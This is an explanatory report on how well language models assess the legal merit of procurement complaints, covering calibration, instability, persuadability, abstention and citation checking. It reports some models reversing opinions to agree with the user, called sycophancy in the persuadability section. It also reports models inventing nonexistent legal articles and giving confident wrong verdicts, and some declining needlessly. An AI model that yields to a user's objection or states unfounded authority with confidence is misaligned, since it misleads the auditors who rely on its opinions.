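All three models scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. The jury found that they mostly repeated provisions already quoted in the exam paper, applied real ones to the wrong point, or cited articles that don't exist. Each judgment also contained errors serious enough to fail it regardless of its marks.

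The appeal in the exam resembles Aurora's low-bid allegation. A bidder had submitted an incomplete document, and the correct answer was that the agency should have asked for the missing part before rejecting the bid. Claude reached a largely correct result but gave poor reasons for it. GPT-4.1 reached a flawed result and, according to the jury, "invented a problem not present in the case", but it scored seven points more than Claude. Claude would have ranked higher if only the outcomes had been scored.

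Karp and colleagues conclude that factual correctness averaged 72% and legal reasoning accuracy was below 40%, but they don't explain how they calculated either figure. The 72% equals the average of GPT-4.1's and Bielik's scores on the knowledge test. It can't be based on the jury's marks for factual analysis, which were no higher than 8 out of 30. "Below 40%" is, if anything, too high, because the jury gave the three judgments an average of only 19 out of 90 (21%) for substance.

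The jury knew that AI had written the texts. This may have lowered the models' marks, though the jury's members said it made no difference. Bias against AI wouldn't explain why the texts cited nonexistent articles.

The models were much better at formal checks. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 extracted facts such as the filing date and the fee paid with about 98% accuracy. This suggests that models can already help check parts of admissibility, such as deadlines. But only 4% of the appeals in that collection were late, so there were few chances to test whether the system would catch a late one.

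### When models do the marking

GPT-4o gave all three judgments 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the jury gave zero, even though its instructions included the correct solution. GPT-4o also barely distinguished Bielik's judgment, which the jury thought deserved disqualification, from the other two.

This makes it hard to interpret one of the newest and most relevant results. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on recent exams for Brazilian judges, which cover the TCU's own legal system. The tasks are an essay, a civil judgment and a criminal judgment (*Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with an average of 6.97 out of 10. Four language models did the marking. They agreed almost perfectly on the ranking but could all have been too generous, so the result may not be as much better than 37 out of 100 as it looks.

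*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement of this kind can mislead. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 analyse cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and asked three senior law students and three other models to mark the analyses for thoroughness. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, scoring 0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each model's marks correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

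The students were less erratic than the figure of 0.09 suggests. Their marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time on a five-point scale, although chance alone would produce a lot of agreement because nearly all the marks were high. But if the students' fine distinctions were mostly random, even an excellent marker couldn't have matched them closely. The study gives good reason to distrust automated marks, but it doesn't show whether the students' marks were better.

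Automated marking is sometimes reliable. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to mark draft appeal judgments and had four legal experts mark a sample of 50 cases. The model's marks correlated strongly with the experts' marks. The 6.97 reported by Pires and colleagues would be stronger evidence if Brazilian examiners had done a similar check.

### Predicting what the court did

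Raina and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to predict the outcomes of 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases, using three different prompts. It was right in 17 cases (77%) with two of the prompts and 18 (82%) with the other. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched the model's score with two prompts and fallen one case short with the other. Raina and colleagues list a bias towards the majority outcome among the model's recurring faults.

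When the prompt included an expert's description of the legal test, the students rated the analyses more thorough, at an average of 4.45 out of 5 compared with 3.95 without it, but the predictions were no more accurate. Across 60 marked analyses, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between thoroughness and a correct prediction. However, each prompt produced only four or five wrong predictions, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

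In one case, GPT-5.4's analysis covered every step but still fell short. A Turkish prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness, but didn't reach a definite conclusion. The Court accepted that the prison had a legal basis, partly because neither side disputed it, a fact missing from the material given to the model. But the analysis also omitted a practical point that required no further information, which is that prison staff can't reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages.

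Appeals are a useful test because the model has to find fault with a judgment that already looks complete. Yang and colleagues collected 7,351 Chinese cases with both the original judgment and the appeal. Courts had affirmed the original judgment in 89.3% of them. For the test, the researchers chose 500 affirmed and 500 reversed judgments, so that always answering "affirmed" would score only 50%.

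The best system was right 67.24% of the time. It used a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 to identify the disputed issues, find statutes, predict the outcome and write the judgment in separate steps. The same model scored 61.42% when it did everything in one step. Two models specially trained on Chinese law scored 35% and 37%, worse than a coin toss. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated even the best system's drafts only about 2.5 out of 5. The task may also have been easier than a real appeal, because the researchers took any new facts from the appeal judgment itself, and the facts judges choose to mention can hint at their decision.

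Neither study shows how well lawyers would have predicted the same outcomes, which may be hard for people too. Posner and Saran mention a 2022 study by Menezes-Neto and Clementino in which much older language models predicted the results of Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts did.

### What a warning from the model is worth

When a model flags a claim as unfounded, the chance that the flag is right depends on the model and on how common unfounded claims are.

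Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 claims are unfounded. A model catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

- Unfounded claims flagged: 80% of 100 = 80
- Sound claims flagged: 10% of 900 = 90
- Share of flags that are right: 80 / (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

An auditor who rejected every flagged claim would be wrong more often than right. The model correctly assesses 80 unfounded claims and 810 sound ones, for an overall accuracy of 89%. Labelling every claim "well founded" would be right 90% of the time but would identify no unfounded claims, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a system.

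The model could still be very useful for choosing which files to reread, although its flags are unreliable as verdicts. The auditor would find four-fifths of the unfounded claims by rereading the 170 flagged files, about a sixth of the total. Only 20 of the other 830 claims (2.4%) would be unfounded.

If half of the 1,000 claims were unfounded, the same model would correctly flag 400 claims and wrongly flag 50, so 89% of its flags would be right. A court can't adopt another court's figure without knowing what share of each court's claims are unfounded.

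The best score in Yang and colleagues' test was 67%. If a system were that accurate on affirmed and reversed judgments alike, only about one in five of the reversals it predicted in ordinary appeals would be right. Out of 1,000 such appeals, 107 would end in reversal, and the system would correctly predict about 72 of those. It would also wrongly predict reversal in about 293 of the 893 cases where the judgment stood.

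### Why the results differ so much

The clarity of the law partly explains the difference in results. Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska left only two possible answers, and even under the South Dakota standard, precedents pointed to one of them. In the human rights cases, GPT-5.4 had to judge whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society, and the students found its reasoning weakest on that question. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5, so the age of the model can't explain why it did worse. Aurora's allegation that a reply was ignored is partly a clear question of fact, but whether the omission invalidates the tender is more like the human rights question.

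Accuracy also depends on who finds the legal material. Posner and Saran supplied every relevant statute and precedent, along with a brief for each side. The arguments in the briefs stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test whether better advocacy would change the answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines that question with 20 model set-ups. In Poland the models relied on search, and more elaborate search didn't reliably help. On the 2025 knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 72% without search, 84% with a simple search of the statutes that used the answer options, and 74% with the full system. Karp and colleagues found that the full system sometimes retrieved similarly worded provisions from unrelated statutes.

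Bielik, which was trained mainly on Polish text, wrote the worst judgment in its test, and the specialised Chinese legal models came last in theirs. Bielik is far smaller than its rivals, so its result is weak evidence about the value of Polish training. But neither study supports choosing a weaker model because it was trained in the local language or on the country's law.

Models may have scored well on some tests because they had memorised the material. Raina and colleagues noticed in early trials that models had memorised well-known cases, so they switched to recent ones, though about half of these could still have been in GPT-5.4's training data. In Poland, GPT-4.1 with the full search system scored 88.4% on questions from past exams and 74% on the new exam. Memorisation might explain some of the drop, but so might a difference in difficulty or the researchers' choice of a system that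 did well on the old questions. Posner and Saran checked for memorisation by asking GPT-5 where their case materials came from, and it confidently named the wrong scholar.

Newer models generally do better, but not always. GPT-4o scored 90% on the car accident test, while its successor GPT-4.1 scored 50%. The models that took the Polish exam date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and today's models would probably get higher marks. It is hard to guess how much higher from the other tests, because the two models with perfect scores on the car accident test were given all the relevant law.

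All these tests also gave the models facts that an examiner, a trial judge or an appeal court had already settled, whereas complaints to the TCU arrive with one side's version. Karp and colleagues did create a label for allegations that a model can't decide because facts are missing, separate from the label for unfounded ones. INACIA's three labels left that distinction unclear. But Karp and colleagues don't report how often the models used the label correctly. None of these studies provides an accuracy figure for allegations like Aurora's claim about the false certificate, where the right answer is that the file lacks the facts to decide it.

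## Does the model know when its legal opinion is weak?

An auditor could work with a model that is often wrong, as long as its weak opinions looked different from its strong ones. The difference might show in a stated probability, in the tone of the prose, or in whether repeated runs on the same file agree. For Aurora's low-bid allegation, the model might state an 80% chance that the claim is grounded in law, write that the hospital "clearly" had to check the price, or answer "grounded" in six runs out of ten. These signals can contradict each other, since a model may write "clearly" in one run and give the opposite answer in the next.

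### How to score a stated probability

To check stated probabilities, researchers need many opinions and a record of which ones were right. They sort the opinions into bins by stated confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives the usual formula, which in plain notation is

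ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where N is the number of opinions and n_b is the number in bin b.

The Brier score skips the bins and penalises each opinion separately:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated probability that opinion i is right, and y_i is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose a model gives 100 opinions, all at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. They all fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, a gap of 20 points. The Brier score is

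(70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) / 100 = (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25

That is no better than saying 50% every time, which also scores 0.25, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) points out. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 30 confident mistakes.

If the model had given every opinion a 70% chance of being right, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.21, but the auditor still wouldn't know which 30 opinions to distrust. If it instead gave 90% to 50 opinions, of which 45 were right, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 were right, the ECE would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.17. An auditor who reread only the opinions rated 50% would then find 25 of the 30 mistakes. A good ECE is therefore not enough to help an auditor find mistakes, because the percentages also have to be lower, on average, for wrong opinions than for right ones.

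### Stated confidence on legal questions

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer AI services 60 cases on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| Service | Right | Average confidence | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
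| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave all 19 of its wrong verdicts a confidence score of 9 or 10, so the scores gave no warning of these errors. Average confidence barely differed between the services, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 88%.

One case turned on whether a 2018 amendment applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that ruling in late 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled, with a confidence of 10. The prompt partly encouraged such answers by telling each service to act as a senior jurist and give a "definitive verdict". Courts that want a model to report its doubts should leave such instructions out of the prompt.

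Results on human rights cases are somewhat better. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) had two models estimate the probability that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 had an ECE of 0.158 and a Brier score of 0.197, and GPT-5.5 had 0.205 and 0.207. Both Brier scores are only a little better than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, chose 100 cases with a violation and 100 without, whereas about 90% of the cases in the full collection had one. A model that had learned how often the Court usually finds a violation would therefore look overconfident on this sample.

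The models were also no better at ranking cases than a simple program that counts words. If you pick one case with a violation and one without, Claude gave the first a higher probability 83% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 85% of the time, compared with about 84% for the word counter. (The word counter had trained on 9,000 of the Court's cases, which is a considerable advantage.)

High confidence can still identify a small group of easy cases. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports forecasts of whether American civil lawsuits would end in a win, a loss or a settlement. The forecasts were right for about 60% of documents. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right 95% to 97% of the time, but they covered only about 5% of documents.

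General tests suggest that models' confidence is least reliable on hard tasks, where an auditor needs it most. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't solve this, because the most accurate of the 15 leading models compared in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) was not the best calibrated.

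Developers can train for calibration directly. A decision model, a new kind of system, is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.028 for Jev, the first decision model, across about 280,000 multiple-choice answers on general subjects. It is unclear whether this calibration carries over to judging the merits of a complaint, since few complaints come with a list of options.

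### What the tone reveals

INACIA's merits step gives a label and a paragraph but no percentage, so an auditor has to judge the system's confidence by the wording. Legal wording is a poor guide, because a model can write "it appears that" before sound and unsound opinions alike. In the human rights test described earlier, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding the Court did not make.

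A hedged answer is also still an answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes instructions for sorting responses into attempts and abstentions. A response that calls the context limited but concludes that the answer is "likely no" counts as an attempt. That seems right, because a busy reader will read it as a "no".

A court could test the words a model uses to express confidence as it would test a stated percentage. It would collect past opinions that said "clearly", "probably" or "arguably" and count how many of each were right. If the "clearly" opinions were right 75% of the time and the "arguably" opinions 72%, auditors would know to ignore the difference in wording.

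### Asking again

Asking a model the same legal question repeatedly reveals some weaknesses that can't be seen in a single confident answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 hard questions from real disputes and asked each model every question several times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different winners across runs, even with randomness set to zero. Newer models still vary. In a later experiment on hard appeals, large commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave their usual answer in 89% to 97% of runs.

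Small changes in the question add to the variation. Carissa Chen asked each of 16 commercial models 100 questions of legal interpretation, roughly 500 times per question, for a total of more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School, the answers changed over time and in response to irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. The school doesn't say how often the answers changed. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also found unstable answers when it systematically reworded questions about 138 insurance scenarios.

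Chen suggests using the instability as a diagnostic. If different models agree across many wordings, the text's meaning may be clear. For Aurora's low-bid allegation, a six-to-four split between runs would be a good reason to reread the precedents. Ten matching answers would be weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake, as GPT-4.1 did in every Wyoming run of the car accident experiment.

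### The order of the evidence

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether a model's opinion depends on what it reads last. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part that pointed to guilt and another that pointed to innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials, the models also gave a rating after the first part. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

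Everyone gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. The table shows by how many points.

| | Final rating only | With an earlier rating midway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

These are differences between raw averages, so they depend slightly on which cases each group received. Even so, GPT-5.2 was much steadier than the people. This counts in favour of newer models, but both models had to reply with only a number, and writing out reasons might change the result in either direction.

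The right-hand column matters for preliminary merit assessments because they are ratings made midway through a case. Suppose a model assesses Aurora's complaint, the hospital then replies, and the auditor asks for an update in the same conversation. The model's input now includes its first opinion. The auditor could avoid this by starting a new conversation with the complete file.

Changing the instructions didn't reliably reduce the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to be meticulous reduced it by 0.32 points but didn't remove it. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased it by 0.39 points, which is awkward for courts because they have good reasons to want justifications.

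Legally irrelevant details about people and companies can also affect a model's judgment. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for a victim effect, the tendency to see victims as more moral, and for halo effects, in which prestige affects unrelated judgments. The models rated a student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale after a classmate broke her iPad, compared with 0.5 points in a study of people. In a discrimination case, the models awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one. The human benchmark was three times as much, so most models were less biased than people on this test.

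Liu ran each prompt only ten times and used one story per effect, so small differences between models mean little. The spread between runs is harder to dismiss, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

### Open to argument, but not too open

A judge should ignore the order of the evidence but not the arguments. Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar, said in The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* that there would otherwise be no point in letting the parties argue, but that a side shouldn't win just because its advocate is more skilful.

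Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of unequal skill acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. Each received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

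The advocates argued each side equally often on average, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each of them win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that half:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25.

All 20 judges were persuadable. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average across all pairs of advocates, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of the time. Within most families of commercial models, larger models were somewhat less persuadable.

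The least persuadable judge was GPT-5-nano, a tiny model, run with minimal reasoning. This doesn't show independence, because a judge that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will also look impartial on the main measure. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, the model's verdict changed in 58% of trials, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict.

To distinguish independence from confusion, the researchers first had each model judge the case without any arguments, then gave it the best advocate's case for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano switched sides 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 switched in 17% to 19% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7% to 11%, depending on how much reasoning they did. The large models therefore seem to resist opposing arguments because they hold to a view of the case. This one-sided test is also closer to what happens with a new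 complaint at the TCU, where the model reads Aurora's arguments before the hospital has answered.

Some models changed their answers for another reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, and in 55% when it saw its own earlier answer followed by the same argument from a user. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If an auditor objects to a draft in a chat window and the model reverses its opinion, the reversal may therefore be weak evidence about the merits.

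Swapping the order of the sides also changed the verdicts of large models, in 11% to 18% of trials for the leading commercial ones. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it saw no arguments, so two runs can disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 15% of the time, which is enough to explain its 11%. The order probably did affect Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree at most 6% of the time, but its verdict changed in 18% of trials.

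It is harder to say how much persuadability is too much. A better lawyer may win by pointing out something the judge missed, which improves the decision. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o argue against itself and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed side won 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the judge, which suggests that legal content has some effect on the decisions. But nobody put the same arguments to human judges. Even two law graduates, asked which of two arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge, agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

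### When the answer should be "inconclusive"

The label "inconclusive" most clearly fits Aurora's false-certificate allegation, because the file lacks the fact that decides the question. The label also fits when a search finds no relevant authority. It fits the low-bid allegation less well, because there the file may be complete and the law unsettled. An arguable claim can still satisfy fumus boni iuris, so a model that called every close question inconclusive would in effect apply a stricter test than the law does.

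Models tend to use the label too rarely. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment, not limited to law, in which models made unstated assumptions about missing information and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. It also cites *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counted how often models chose an answer when none was right and how often they rejected every answer when one was right. Each of 5,314 questions contained a passage from an American court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to pick what the cited case had held. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the correct answer. Six generative models, most of them small and cheap, picked a holding in 38% to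 86% of those questions. Jev did so in 30%, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was an option, compared with 4% for the best generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Jev's caution looks less useful when the search usually finds the right authority. If it does so in 900 of 1,000 searches, Demir's figures imply about 144 wrong citations for Jev and 128 for Gemini, because Jev picks the wrong holding more often when the right one is available. Jev would also decline needlessly about 236 times, compared with 38 for Gemini.

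Combining two models worked better than relying on the most cautious one. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but the share sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A court would probably accept more unnecessary referrals to avoid wrong citations, since looking up a ruling takes minutes and a wrong citation can end up in a decision.

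A model can also use the label "inconclusive" too often. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. She joined the majority, and a model that declines to discuss the case without a citation fails to correct the user. If a model answered "inconclusive" on Aurora's ignored reply, despite the upload receipt in the file, the auditor would have to do all the work and might wrongly conclude that the evidence was weak. The label is most useful when the model also names the missing item, such as the original certificate or confirmation from its issuer.

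How sure a model should be before anyone relies on it depends on what mistakes cost. Saka gives a simple rule, which assumes that human review catches the error. Skip the review only if the model's calibrated confidence exceeds

1 − (cost of a review / cost of a mistake)

If the human work on a TCU case costs an estimated $1,750 and wrongly closing Aurora's complaint would cost $200,000 (an invented figure), the threshold is 1 − 1,750 / 200,000, or about 99%. Even the most confident forecasts in the civil litigation study fell short of that.

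## How can the opinion be checked against statute and precedent?

Suppose a model drafts the following paragraph about Aurora's low-bid allegation. The ruling it cites is invented, like Aurora itself.

> Article 59 required the hospital to let Aurora show that its price was workable. In Ruling A, the TCU held that an agency "must always give the bidder an opportunity to justify its price". The allegation is well founded.

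An auditor can test this paragraph with six questions, which run roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Does the cited authority exist?
2. Does it contain the quotation?
3. Does it support the proposition?
4. Was it in force at the relevant date, and has a later ruling overruled it?
5. Does it bind the body that has to decide?
6. Has the draft left out contrary authority?

### Does the ruling exist, and does it contain the quotation?

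Software can look up the ruling's number in a database. It should compare the name and date too, because a model may attach a real reference to the wrong case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a reference that supposedly led to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* but belonged to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The lookup fails when the database has gaps. The test material contained 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as invented, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Anyone who gets a "not found" result should therefore check another database before calling the ruling fake. The TCU can check citations of its own rulings more easily because it holds the originals.

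A program can check a quotation by searching for it in the ruling's text. It usually has to tolerate small differences, because line breaks and scanning errors would cause many false alarms if it demanded an exact match. But it could then miss a small change that alters the meaning, such as "must" in place of "may", or an added "always" that turns a decision about particular circumstances into a general duty. It is safer to show the auditor the original sentence next to the draft.

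To test whether a language model can detect misquotations, Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words in real quotations with synonyms. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for and read cases, detected 95% of the changes. It detected only 53% of wrong page references, partly because the page numbers of many US cases are available only in paid databases.

A lawyer still has to check whose words are being quoted. A TCU ruling can include the auditors' proposal as well as the minister's view. In the Minas Gerais case, the auditors and the minister disagreed about suspending the tender, so an exact quotation from the auditors would have misstated the TCU's decision.

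### Does it support the proposition?

Suppose that in Ruling A the agency had automatically rejected a bid for building work because the price was below a fixed percentage of the estimate, and the TCU objected that a formula doesn't take a bidder's costs into account. The hospital used no formula but acted on Boreal's appeal. Ruling A may still help Aurora, but a lawyer has to decide whether its reasoning applies to the hospital's decision.

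Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Checking that the authority exists would not have revealed that mistake.

Software can retrieve the cited passage and have a second model compare it with the draft. In *Judging AI*, US district judge Xavier Rodriguez (2025) describes Clearbrief, a commercial program that scores how well the cited authority supports each sentence. His chambers use it to check draft opinions before publication.

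The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, including invented cases, altered quotations and misdescribed rulings. For every 100 planted errors, the GPT-5 agent found about 84 but raised roughly 120 false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8, found about 63 and raised roughly 20 false alarms. A court that wants to miss as few errors as possible would prefer the GPT-5 agent, if its staff have time to check every flag. A rushed auditor might do better with Claude Code, because people who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the flags.

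Half of the excerpts in the test contained a planted error. If errors are rarer in a court's own drafts, an even larger share of the flags will be false. But the software also found more than ten genuine citation errors that the briefs' authors had made years before language models were in use.

### Was it in force, and has anyone overruled it?

The opinion has to be checked against the version of the statute that applied on the relevant date. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 51% cited law that has since changed.

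In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim because the law at the time didn't list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added them in 2015. A model's opinion wrongly favored the sister when it was given the current text, but was correct when it was given the old text. The section number is the same in both versions, so a program that checks only section numbers won't detect the error.

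The researchers gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections in either the old or the current version and marked the answers out of ten. The current version lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points when an amendment had changed the rule in question, and by 0.79 points when the law had been repealed. It did not lower scores when an amendment had changed only the wording. The losses may look small because no model scored more than 5.8 even with the right text, which left limited room for scores to fall.

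Software can handle much of this if the database stores every version of a statute with its dates, but a lawyer has to decide which date counts and whether transitional rules apply. For Aurora, suppose Ruling A interprets the procurement law that Law 14.133/2021 replaced. A program can flag the old law's number, but lawyers would have to argue whether the duty survives under an article that uses the word "may".

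Precedents need a different check, because a ruling's text doesn't change when a later court overrules it. American lawyers use commercial services called citators, whose editors read later cases and attach warning flags to earlier ones. CourtListener has no such information. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two comparative studies in which the leading citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments, such as overrulings.

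Demir and Canbaz tested whether models could do the editors' work. For each of 239 later cases, they gave the models the paragraphs that discussed the earlier ruling and asked whether the later court had invalidated the ruling, criticised it, limited it, noted a conflict, or merely cited it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 79.1%, but always answering "limited" would have scored about 65%. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 rulings that were no longer valid, so an auditor relying on it alone would have treated the other nine as usable.

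For *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one, and gave each model the full text of the later decision.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which case or cases did this decision overrule? | 73% | 71% |
| Did this decision overrule that earlier case? (always yes) | 42% | 75% |
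| Did the earlier case overrule this decision? (always no) | 100% | 100% |

The two models failed differently on the second question. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times, which would at least prompt an auditor to check the text. GPT-5 did so only three times and wrongly answered "false" 55 times. The perfect scores on the third question are weak evidence of legal understanding, because the dates alone are enough to establish that an 1896 case can't overrule one from 1914.

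GPT-5 answered the first question correctly about 82% of the time for decisions from 1954 or later, but only 35% of the time for decisions from before 1882. The second figure is rough because it is based on just 17 cases. Both models have since been superseded. In a 2026 test of newer agents, described below, questions about whether a rule was still valid were no harder than average.

All these tests of overruling also gave the model the right later case. An auditor first has to find that case, and a search that starts from Ruling A won't necessarily lead to the decision that overruled it.

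### Does it bind this body, and what has the draft left out?

Whether a precedent binds depends on which body decided it, when, and how that body relates to the one now deciding. Software can supply those facts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalizes the common-law rules for when a precedent binds, with two exceptions. A precedent that would otherwise bind does not if a later court overruled it or if it was decided *per incuriam*, meaning that it went against a binding precedent itself. The model does not specify which cases fall under these exceptions, so someone has to enter that information.

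A draft can fail this check even when its authorities are genuine and relevant. A state court of accounts' ruling on low bids may persuade the TCU but does not bind it. The TCU suspended the Minas Gerais tender even though the federal judge had refused to. The auditor would want to know whether the full court or only one of its chambers decided Ruling A.

The last check, for contrary rulings the opinion leaves out, is the hardest to automate because the opinion gives no citation to look up. Software has to search for the opposite proposition, such as "the agency may reject a low bid without asking the bidder", and a lawyer has to decide when to stop looking. The search fails if it uses the same words as the first one or if the database doesn't contain the contrary ruling.

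A preliminary assessment is especially prone to this kind of omission because the model may have read only the complainant's side. Rodriguez saw a possible example after a voting-rights trial in Texas. The parties disagreed about the legal test for a free-speech claim, and an AI tool that had only the case documents applied the plaintiffs' test. Rodriguez suspects that it chose that test because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. He had chosen the same test himself, so the outcome was right, but the number of briefs a party files is not a sound reason to adopt its test.

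Suppose a second search finds Ruling B, a later decision in which the TCU read "may" as leaving the choice to the agency. The auditor could then correct the paragraph:

> Article 59 allows an agency to check whether a low bid is workable. Under the previous law, Ruling A required the agency to hear the bidder before rejecting a bid by formula. Ruling B treats the check as optional. The allegation is arguable.

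This version is less satisfying to read, but it may still be enough to establish fumus boni iuris, and it shows the minister the actual point of disagreement.

### How retrieval brings in the wrong law

Many of the errors in the first draft could begin with the search. In a typical system, a program cuts statutes and rulings into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, picks the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the language model. INACIA starts by matching words instead. Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles the question, not how much legal authority it has.

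The simplest failure is an opinion that covers the wrong provisions or parties. Rodriguez asked his tool, Merlin, for an opinion on one provision of a Texas election law and got 12 pages, only two or three of them relevant. The rest covered other provisions and included parties who had already left the case. He suspects the cause was that witnesses had discussed several provisions at once without saying which legal claim each answer concerned. When he specified the parties, the provision and the topics in a second request, Merlin produced accurate and specific findings of fact. He could write that request because he had already tried the case. An auditor who asks for a first opinion instead of reading the file is less able to specify what the opinion should cover.

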